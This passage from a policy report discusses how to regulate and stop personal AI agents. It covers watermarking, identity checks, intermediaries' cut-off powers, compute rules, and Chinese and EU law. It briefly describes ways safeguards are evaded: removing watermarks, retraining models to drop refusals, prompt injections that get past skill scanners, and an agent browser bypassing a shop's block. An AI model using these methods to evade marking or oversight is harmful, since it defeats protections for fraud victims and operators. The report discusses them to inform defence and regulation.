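Article 50 of the EU AI Act is broader. It requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50, so a provider can't avoid the duty by publishing the code. Article 50 has applied since 2 August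 2026. The amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 did not change that date, but they gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-made content.

The duty is hard to apply to personal agents, such as the one that answered the brother's question about the iPad from its operator's account. A provider could have the harness add a short notice to such messages by default, but the operator could delete it. It also isn't clear that a general-purpose harness would legally count as "intended" to interact with the brother. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

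A disclosure duty is most useful against businesses that would prefer their customers not to know they are talking to a machine. Someone already committing fraud is unlikely to obey a disclosure rule. Widespread disclosure by honest operators could slightly help fraudsters if people began to assume that any message without a notice came from a human.

### Marks on AI-made content

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, as far as this is technically feasible. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, unless they are using AI for purely personal purposes. Providers can mark content by attaching a signed record of its origin, but anyone can remove the record, and many websites do so when they process an upload. Providers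 can also embed a watermark, which is a pattern within the content itself.

A common kind of text watermark uses a secret rule to split the model's possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the program slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens. Suppose 70% of tokens are favoured in marked text and 50% in ordinary text. A marked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 140 favoured ones, and an unmarked passage would reach that number by chance less than once in a million times. A marked message of 20 tokens, about the length of a text asking someone to pay the plumber, would contain about 14 favoured ones, but roughly 6% of unmarked messages of that length would contain at least 14 too. A filter that blocked every message with that many would therefore also block many honest ones.

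The provider of a hosted model can apply the watermark on its own servers, where the user can't switch it off. But an open-weight model's tokens are picked by a program on the operator's machine, so the operator can remove the watermarking rule. Developers can try to train the watermark into the weights instead, but it may not survive later changes to the model. The operator can also use another, unmarked model to rephrase the text.

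The law can therefore require the developer of an open model to release it with marking switched on, and many operators would probably leave it on. But the law can't ensure that every copy keeps the mark, so much of the content that people most want to detect will be unmarked. Even among established products, Staufer and colleagues found that only 3 of 30 agents could watermark the media they generated.

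### Privacy, anonymity and gatekeeping

As an agent does more for its operator, the record of its activity reveals more about the operator's life. The parent's agent reads the school's emails, pays for the trip and perhaps books a doctor's appointment. If it used the same identifier each time, companies or governments could combine the records. Chan and Ezell's group argue that the amount of information collected should depend on the risk, and that investigators should have to show a compelling need before seeing a name. That would limit official misuse, but somebody would still have to store the names securely, and Moltbook failed to protect its users' email addresses.

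Requiring agents to be identified could also discourage anonymous speech. A whistleblower might use an agent to publish documents, and a dissident might use one to translate and post articles. Chan and Wei's group accept that a loss of anonymity could hinder whistleblowing and expose people to harassment, and conclude that identity binding won't suit every use. The obvious compromise is to require identity binding for payments and other high-risk actions but not for speech. Some victims would then have no remedy. The agent that defamed Shambaugh only wrote and published, so its operator could have stayed anonymous under this compromise.

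As with approved harnesses, large companies might end up deciding which agents may use the internet. If banks and popular websites admitted only agents from a few approved providers, people would have to use those providers even when their agents collected too much data or worked badly in the user's language. Cloudflare already requires operators to register before it counts their traffic as verified. Chan and Ezell's group respond to this concern by pointing to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues websites free security certificates. A similar body could issue identifiers to anyone who runs their own agent. Web Bot Auth is similarly open, since anyone with a web address can publish a key without asking permission.

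Free, automatic credentials like those from Let's Encrypt would work for recognising agents but much less well for tracing them. Let's Encrypt can be free and automatic because it checks only that the applicant controls a web address, and a fraudster can pass that check as easily as an honest user. An issuer that verified legal identities would need staff, documents and some power to refuse applicants, which would make it a gatekeeper itself. Competition between issuers could limit that power, as long as banks and websites accepted credentials from all of them.

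## Which companies can stop an agent that someone else is running?

The companies that provide an agent's model, server, accounts and payment services can each cut off their service without knowing the operator's legal name, so they can act against an agent that nobody has traced. How much they can do depends largely on where the model runs.

### Model providers

The provider of a hosted model has the most power to stop an agent, because the agent needs the model for every step. The provider can read every prompt, and every customer accepts a usage policy that allows the provider to refuse requests, slow the account down or close the account.

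Providers often cut off users who break their rules. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. But a ban may come late. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a suspected Chinese state group using Claude Code to target about 30 organisations. It spent ten days working out the scale of the operation and banned accounts as it found them, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

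A provider can also cut off all its users at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer can't do this with a model whose weights it has published.

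Providers can also single out particular harnesses. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside harnesses that imitated Claude Code to use flat-fee Claude subscriptions. In April it told subscribers that those plans would no longer cover use through tools such as OpenClaw, and that they would have to pay separately for that use. The installer for OpenClaw 2.0 still looks for a Claude subscription, so these terms have not ended the integration between the two products. Anthropic acted mostly because of the cost of serving agents that run all day, but a provider could use the same methods against a harness it considered dangerous.

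### Clouds, repositories and registries

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can read their requests. If the customer rents a bare machine instead, the company normally sees only the bill, the network traffic and how hard the processors are working. It can still switch the machine off under its acceptable-use policy, usually after someone complains. Many people also rent a small server just for the harness. Losing that server stops the agent until the operator copies a few files to another server.

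A model repository is a website where people download model weights. The largest, Hugging Face, can see which accounts download a model, and its content policy lets it remove the model or make people apply for access. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere. A repository has no contact with a model after the download, so removal mainly affects people who don't already have a copy and don't know where else to look.

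Skill registries are in a similar position, although their moderation probably does more good because most people who install a malicious skill don't mean to. After security firms found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's developers arranged in February 2026 for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to check every skill. ClawHub now blocks downloads of skills that the scan judges malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans every skill daily. The developers cautioned that a cleverly worded prompt injection could still get through, since it contains no malicious code for a scanner to recognise. Removing a skill from the registry also doesn't delete it from machines that already have it, and an operator who wants a harmful skill can write one.

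### Messaging platforms and shops

Messaging platforms can block an agent from their services wherever its model runs. An OpenClaw agent on Telegram uses a token that Telegram issues and can revoke. Telegram can also read what its bots send. WhatsApp can't read messages because they are encrypted, but it can see when a new account writes to 400 strangers in an hour, and its terms allow it to close the account.

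WhatsApp said it had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. In one case it worked with OpenAI against a centre in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write an opening message with a link to a WhatsApp chat. OpenAI could see the group writing the message and WhatsApp could see where the victims went next, so each company had information the other lacked.

Shops can also refuse agents, but Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, shows that the law helps them less than they would like. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When the user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

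Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it added a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that a new version of Comet bypassed it within 24 hours. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity did this knowingly. That October, Kaba (2025) wrote to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, complaining chiefly that Comet's agents operated covertly (*Demand to Cease and Desist*). Comet did not send the label that would have let Amazon detect when a user had switched on an agent and block it.

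Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts, but the appeals court suspended the order and then set it aside on 4 August. Smith (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court reasoned that this can't be the Assistant, because it is a tool. The court also reasoned that Perplexity doesn't access Amazon's computers, because accessing a computer means entering it, and Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's computer but never communicate directly with Amazon's.

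The court was also cautious because the Act is primarily a criminal law, and courts must resolve real ambiguity in such laws against liability. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the Act (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

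Smith confined the ruling to these facts. The court left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself would count as entering the shop's servers, and whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore describes Amazon's loss as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine. An agent whose browser runs on its provider's servers might fare worse in court, because the provider's computers would contact Amazon directly.

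On 10 September the same court turned down a further request from Amazon (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then relied more on its contract with users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September and showed users a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the Conditions of Use they had accepted. A day later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove that, it may be able to argue that the August ruling rested on the wrong facts.

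For someone running OpenClaw at home, the contract matters most. That person is plainly the one accessing the shop, and the shop can close their account, but it first has to notice the agent. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, yet Amazon managed to block it, so a large company can sometimes recognise an unsigned agent. Recognising a program that thousands of people have each set up differently would probably be harder.

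### Payment firms

Payment firms see little of what an agent does, but they see the payment, which matters most in a fraud. When the mother in the earlier example pays the supposed plumber, her bank knows the amount and the receiving account. The bank that holds that account may notice 400 strangers paying into it within a week. Either bank can refuse or freeze the payment. Most countries require banks to check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Since October 2024, UK law has also let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Most other intermediaries have a right to act but no comparable duty, though some may be liable if they don't.

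Payment firms can also pressure other intermediaries. Civitai, a website that shares image-generating models, lost its card processor in May 2025 over explicit material. Although no court or regulator had ordered it to, the site then banned models made to depict real people, saying that new payment partners required this.

A fraudster can avoid the banks by asking for cryptocurrency or gift cards. But many victims are unfamiliar with these payment methods, and some people will become suspicious when someone posing as a plumber asks for gift cards.

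| Intermediary | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented servers | Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Reads every request and can close the account | Has no control unless it is also the host | Has no control |
| Cloud company | Can switch off a rented machine that runs the harness | Can switch off the model, and may be able to read requests | Has no control unless the harness is on a rented machine |
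| Model repository | Plays no part | Can refuse new downloads | Can refuse new downloads |
| Skill registry | Can block or flag a skill | Can block or flag a skill | Can block or flag a skill |
| Messaging platform or shop | Can close the account the agent uses | Can close the account the agent uses | Can close the account the agent uses |
| Payment firm | Can refuse or freeze payments | Can refuse or freeze payments | Can refuse or freeze payments |

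When someone runs an agent on a model at home instead of a hosted one, no company can see what the agent is planning. Other companies see only its results, such as a message or a payment, and they may never notice an agent that neither uses an account nor moves money.

### What it costs to do without a cloud

How many people can avoid the cloud depends mainly on memory. A computer needs to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed, and operators often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, to save space. The memory for the weights is then roughly

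memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × 0.5

with some more for the text the model is working on.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, so its weights take about 800 gigabytes. A server with eight of NVIDIA's 141-gigabyte H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and can hold them comfortably. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting one costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use.

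Two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each, roughly the $30,000 set-up that OpenClaw's developers recommend, could also hold the weights. V4 Pro uses only about 49 billion of its parameters to produce each token, so the set-up has to read only about 25 gigabytes of weights for each one. If its memory can supply around 800 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most 32 tokens a second, and in practice fewer, which is fast enough for one agent but much too slow for a hundred.

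The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss has 21 billion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up 10.5 gigabytes, but the actual download is about 13 because some of the weights are less compressed. The model fits on a gaming graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which costs around $500.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | gpt-oss, smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1.6 trillion | 21 billion |
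| Memory for the weights | About 800 GB | About 13 GB |
| Cheapest practical way to own the hardware | About $30,000 | About $500 |
| Renting eight H200 chips, at $3 each per hour | $24 an hour | Unnecessary |

Ordinary fraud needs very little computing power. A gaming card that produces 50 tokens a second can write 400 false payment reminders of 150 tokens each in 20 minutes. A small model can also hold a conversation with a victim or write a blog post attacking somebody. It will make more mistakes than a large one, but a fraudster who contacts enough people can succeed despite some mistakes.

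Breaking into well-defended computer systems takes a more capable model, and doing it on the scale of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also takes many agents working in parallel. Someone doing this with open-weight models would probably still have to rent servers or spend far more than $30,000. Retraining a very large model to remove its refusals usually requires a data centre too, because it takes several times more memory than running the model, although other people may already have published a version without refusals. Cloud companies are therefore much better placed to prevent large-scale hacking than to prevent scams. The rent is small compared with what an extortion group hopes to earn, though, so the price alone won't deter many groups.

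### Checking who rents computing power

A cloud company can switch off a server only if it has reason to suspect the customer. Banks deal with a similar problem by checking customers' identities before opening an account, and several proposals would extend these "know your customer" checks to buyers of computing power.

The first American plan for identity checks on cloud customers, an executive order of January 2021, was aimed at hacking. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators could catch up. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme aimed at AI, in which companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would identify the customers who used it, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government.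 In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained powerful models. It had not made the rules final when the administration changed a year later.

Since then, export controls have done more to shape customer checks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these controls to stop China and some other countries from obtaining advanced chips. In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule added renting out computing power to the bureau's list of warning signs for exporters, but the next administration chose not to enforce the rule. In January 2026, a new chip rule in the Federal Register required certain buyers to screen remote users, and required exporters applying for a licence to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

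According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The export controls therefore did not stop a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip from using one in another country over the internet. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls this way.

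A US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement also applies if the centre's customers have an ultimate parent based in one of those places. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence.

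"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s in one data centre or several linked ones. An H200 has the same score, so the eight that could run V4 Pro add up to about 1% of the threshold.

This rule concerns China's access to computing power and has little to do with agents. It depends on where the customer is based and how much computing power the data centre provides, and hardly at all on how the chips are used. It would cover a data centre that rented 1,000 chips to a Shanghai film studio for special effects, but not one that rented eight to a fraudster in Ohio. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have been more useful against agents, because police can start an investigation from a record of who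 rented a server.

The main difficulty with a customer check designed for agents is that it would need a much lower threshold. Very few customers rent 760 chips, so a cloud company can look at each of them carefully, but thousands of universities and small firms rent eight. Asking all of them for identification would reveal little about what they planned to do, and a criminal could use a stolen identity or a host in a country that doesn't require the check.

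### The costs of relying on private companies

Companies that control access to agents have commercial interests of their own. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and one of its objections to Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Customers would care more about its complaint that Muse appears to store their passwords, though Meta says Muse can't see the passwords. A shop can have good security and commercial reasons to exclude a rival, and outsiders will struggle to tell which was decisive. Smith found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited and thought that banning the Assistant would reduce consumer choice.

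Messaging platforms raise the same concern. In January 2026 Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants from its WhatsApp service for businesses but kept its own assistant in the app. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy during an investigation. Competition law can therefore limit how intermediaries use their power, but usually only when the party harmed is large enough to get a regulator's attention.

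Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, raises a different objection, that model providers can end up with "authority without consequence". They know their models well, but they don't know a business's contracts, local rules or reasons for a particular action, and they don't face the consequences of wrongly blocking it. Wang would let providers limit what a model can do and leave the final decision on each action to the business responsible for it. That makes sense for a hospital or a law firm, but it would be a poor rule for an anonymous operator, who may never be held responsible for what the agent does.

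Some wrongful cut-offs are unavoidable because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to criminals, and an automated check flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 criminals and 99,900 honest customers. If the provider closed every flagged account, more than nine in ten closures would be mistakes. Human reviewers can reduce these mistakes, but they cost money, and criminals can carry on during the review.

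When Anthropic acted against harnesses posing as Claude Code, its abuse filters also automatically banned some users by mistake, and it had to reverse those bans. An operator whose agent handles their email, calendar and shopping can lose a lot in a day without it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for closing an account and to hear complaints, but it's less clear how far these duties apply to a company that only supplies a model.

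Strict enforcement can also push users towards hosts that don't monitor them. After Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Someone banned from a hosted language model can similarly switch to an open-weight model, and these are improving. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

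Closing a criminal's account still sets the criminal back, since they have to accept a weaker model, pay for hardware or find a new host, and the scheme may collapse in the meantime. But the provider can no longer see what the criminal does next. So a provider that discovers a fraud may do better to tell the messaging platforms and banks involved before it closes the account, as long as the delay doesn't leave victims exposed. They can keep looking for the same phone numbers and accounts after the criminal has moved to a model run at home.

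## What do rules in China, the European Union and Singapore require of these agents?

Most intermediaries may act against a harmful agent but don't have to unless a government requires it. Governments can also put duties on the people who build and run agents. China has issued guidance written for OpenClaw and similar programs. The EU applies a general law on AI that it proposed in 2021, before such agents existed, and Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance. In practice, whether any of these works for an agent that one person runs at home depends on whether an authority could find the agent and stop it.

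### China's response to OpenClaw

The Chinese state first restricted these agents in its own workplaces. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. An employer can enforce such a rule because it owns the computers and can discipline its staff. The notices did not ban the public from using OpenClaw.

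On 22 March, the national computer emergency response centre and an industry association issued advice for everyone else. According to Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026), it covered individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. The two bodies told users not to install OpenClaw on their everyday work computers, give it administrator rights or keep sensitive personal data in it. They told cloud companies to assess the service's security and better protect the machines they rent out. The centre had already issued an alert, which China Services Info's report of the same title summarises. In it, the centre warned that the default settings left many copies open to connections from any internet address without a password, and that OpenClaw might store access keys and chat records unencrypted.

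All of this advice protects operators from attackers, so a fraudster could also follow it to secure an agent used for fraud.

On 31 March, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a draft guide to open-source agents of the "OpenClaw class", according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*. The final version of 1 July dropped OpenClaw from the title and covers AI agents in general. Its guidance runs from assessment and preparation through use to suspension, and it calls for a security assessment before deployment, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026).

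Summaries of the final guide differ on whom it addresses. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) mentions organisations, while USITO, an American trade group in Beijing, says in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* that the guide is also meant to support individuals. The difference has little practical effect, because a TC260 practice guideline ranks below a national standard and carries no penalties of its own. An inspector might still use it to judge what a careful company would have done.

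### The Opinions of 8 May 2026

China's broadest document on agents is the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, issued it jointly with the two ministries responsible for economic planning and for industry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes a full English translation. Much of the document is industrial policy. It lists 19 areas where China wants more agents, from farming to the courts, and it carries out a 2025 plan that aims for more than 70% of users to have adopted agents and similar applications by 2027.

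The Opinions divide an agent's decisions into three levels: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users should always be able to know what the agent decided and have the final say. In the earlier example, the parent's agent might send a homework reminder without asking but need permission to pay for the school trip. But the Opinions don't assign particular actions to levels, so someone still has to decide whether a £5 payment needs the same permission as a £500 one.

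The Opinions also vary the controls by sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's own regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing, testing and recalls. To file, a company registers its product with the regulator and supplies documents about it, as Chinese companies already do before offering a chatbot to the public. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies assessing themselves, on reporting, and on rules set by platforms and industry bodies. OpenClaw on a home computer would normally fall into the second group.

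Another passage proposes "exploring" a registration platform for agents, which is a research task for now. The platform would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers, deployment and capabilities. If banks and messaging platforms required such an identity, it could work like the agent identifiers described earlier, with the state issuing it.

### Do the Opinions bind anyone?

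Commentators disagree about whether the Opinions are binding. Nair (2026), writing for the news site Forkast, describes them as one of two binding regulations that China "activated" on 15 July. Xinhua calls them guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a notice on the Chinese government's website.

The text supports Xinhua's account. It contains no start date or penalties, and most of its sentences are instructions to officials to study, explore, encourage or improve something. In the accompanying questions and answers, the Cyberspace Administration said that the three bodies would next work on supporting policies, which suggests that the rules are not complete. Chinese law also distinguishes regulations from policy documents of this kind, which cannot create penalties under the Administrative Penalty Law.

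The July date belongs to a separate set of rules, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services*, which bind companies that provide chatbots imitating human companions. Those measures took effect on 15 July, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). TC260 also published its final guide on agents in July, which may have added to the confusion.

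The Opinions still matter, because Chinese officials are expected to carry out policy documents and companies usually prepare for the rules that follow. Cullen International's *The rise of AI agents in China triggers new industrial and security policies* (2026) calls China the first country to regulate agents specifically, and cites amendments to its Cybersecurity Law and new regulations and standards. But the binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer a service. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and someone who runs an agent only for themselves offers no such service.

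### The EU AI Act, applied to one operator

Suppose a translator in Lyon downloads OpenClaw and runs it with an open-weight model on her home computer. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models and AI systems, and it defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from input how to produce output. OpenClaw cannot do that without a model, so there may be no AI system on her computer until she connects the two, which almost certainly creates one.

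The provider of that system is harder to identify. The model's developer is the provider of the model. The OpenClaw Foundation is the natural candidate for the whole agent, because it designs, names and distributes the harness for this use, but it doesn't supply the model. A provider must also place the system on the market or put it into service. Under the Act, a product counts as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, though it can be free. A non-profit with paid staff and corporate donors might or might not meet that condition.

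The provider might instead be the translator, because the Act lets a person put a system into service for their own use and she assembled this combination. But it would be strange to treat somebody who clicked through an installer as a provider, and she has not put her own name or trademark on anything. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, an authority could reasonably conclude that the provider of a home-made agent is the foundation, the translator or nobody.

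Her position as the operator, or deployer, is clearer because the Act's definition excludes people who use an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. If the agent only handles her private email, she has no duties as a deployer. If it sends invoices to her clients, she becomes a deployer, but she has few duties unless the system is high-risk.

### When the agent becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. It is also generally high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. These include education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts, but not sorting email.

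It was unclear how this test would apply to a general-purpose agent, because such an agent has no single intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider limits its intended purpose and consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

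If the final guidelines keep this position, the foundation would have to write its documentation carefully. The documentation might rule out hiring decisions while the foundation's registry offered a CV-ranking skill written by a stranger, and it is unclear whether the registry would count as part of the provider's materials. The strict reading would make it harder for a large company to escape the rules with a sentence in its terms of service, but a volunteer project could then face obligations that only a company with lawyers could meet.

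The operator can also make an agent high-risk. Say the translator now runs a five-person agency and has the agent rank job applicants. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the duties of its provider. She would need to manage risks continuously, write technical documentation, keep logs, arrange for human oversight, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. The original provider would have to help her, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Few agencies of that size would do all this for a free program, and many would probably not know they had to.

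Fraud is not one of the eight areas, so an agent is not high-risk just because it asks strangers to pay a false plumber's bill. It may fall under Article 5, which prohibits some uses of AI, including manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age. An operator who defrauds pensioners for a living could hardly claim the exemption for personal, non-professional activity. But fraud was already a crime throughout the EU, and the Act does little to help police find fraudsters, who now have another reason to stay hidden.

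### What the open-source exemptions remove

Article 2(12) of the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50, the disclosure duty discussed earlier. OpenClaw's MIT licence qualifies. The exemption changes little, because the Act places hardly any duties on systems outside those three categories. For example, the developer of a closed-source program for sorting email would have almost as few duties as the developer of an open-source one. A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the software or making money from it in other ways, such as paid support.

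The exemption for models, in Article 53(2), has more effect. Providers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is excused from the first two duties but not the others. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, so many models that people call open get no exemption.

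The exemption disappears for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. A common approximation for the amount of training is

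training calculations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. A large open-weight model can therefore be above or below the threshold, while models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card are usually far below it.

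A person who retrains a downloaded model to remove its refusals normally takes on none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold spares thousands of harmless hobbyists from paperwork, but it also exempts the modification that matters most for misuse.

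The Act's duties start on different dates, and in June 2026 the EU postponed those for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Apply from | Who is affected when someone runs an open agent at home |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | The operator, if the use is not purely personal, and any provider |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | The developer of the model |
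| Disclosure, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Mainly the provider of the system, if there is one |
| High-risk uses in the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 | The provider, or an operator who adapts the agent for such a use |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Rarely anyone |

Developers who released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

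### The critique by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt

Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati work on AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit, and Noam Kolt is a law professor in Jerusalem. They argue that the EU's AI Act covers agents on paper but was designed for a different kind of technology.

Their first objection is that the Act regulates a fixed product. It assumes that a provider can describe a model or system, identify its risks and reduce them before release. But an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it gets afterwards. The translator's agent became high-risk when she gave it a folder of CVs, without any change to its code. The Act's categories are hard to apply even to ordinary AI. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

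Responsibility is also split among many parties. A home agent may combine a Chinese company's model, an American foundation's harness, skills by several strangers and settings chosen by the operator, and none of them sees the whole system. People who write skills and tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act mostly leaves their duties to contracts with the company that uses their work, and it doesn't require such a contract for most tools published under an open-source licence. The duties also don't always fall on the person with the most control. Providers must build high-risk systems with measures that let people oversee and stop them, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put all of those measures into practice. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people, which could require much of the same if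 authorities interpret it broadly.

Finally, regulators check agents only occasionally, mainly through reports they receive before a release and at intervals afterwards. A report on a program that changes as often as OpenClaw would soon be out of date. The EU also has few people to read the reports. Its AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and only some of them work on safety or enforcement. By comparison, METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, employs about 30 people just to study the risks of advanced models acting as agents. The AI Office pays technical specialists $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

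Gardhouse and colleagues mostly assume an agent that is high-risk and runs on a model with systemic risk, the case in which the Act imposes the most obligations. A home agent on a small open-weight model may meet neither condition. Their criticism therefore applies even more strongly to OpenClaw than to the business agents they mainly have in mind.

Their remedy is less convincing for private operators. They want regulators to continuously monitor how agents behave in practice. A bank could reasonably report to a regulator every week on an agent that approves loans, but to monitor the translator's agent in the same way, the regulator would need to see her email. They also suggest relying more on existing law, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. That seems more promising, because those laws deal with what somebody did, however the software is classified.

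### The case for the Act

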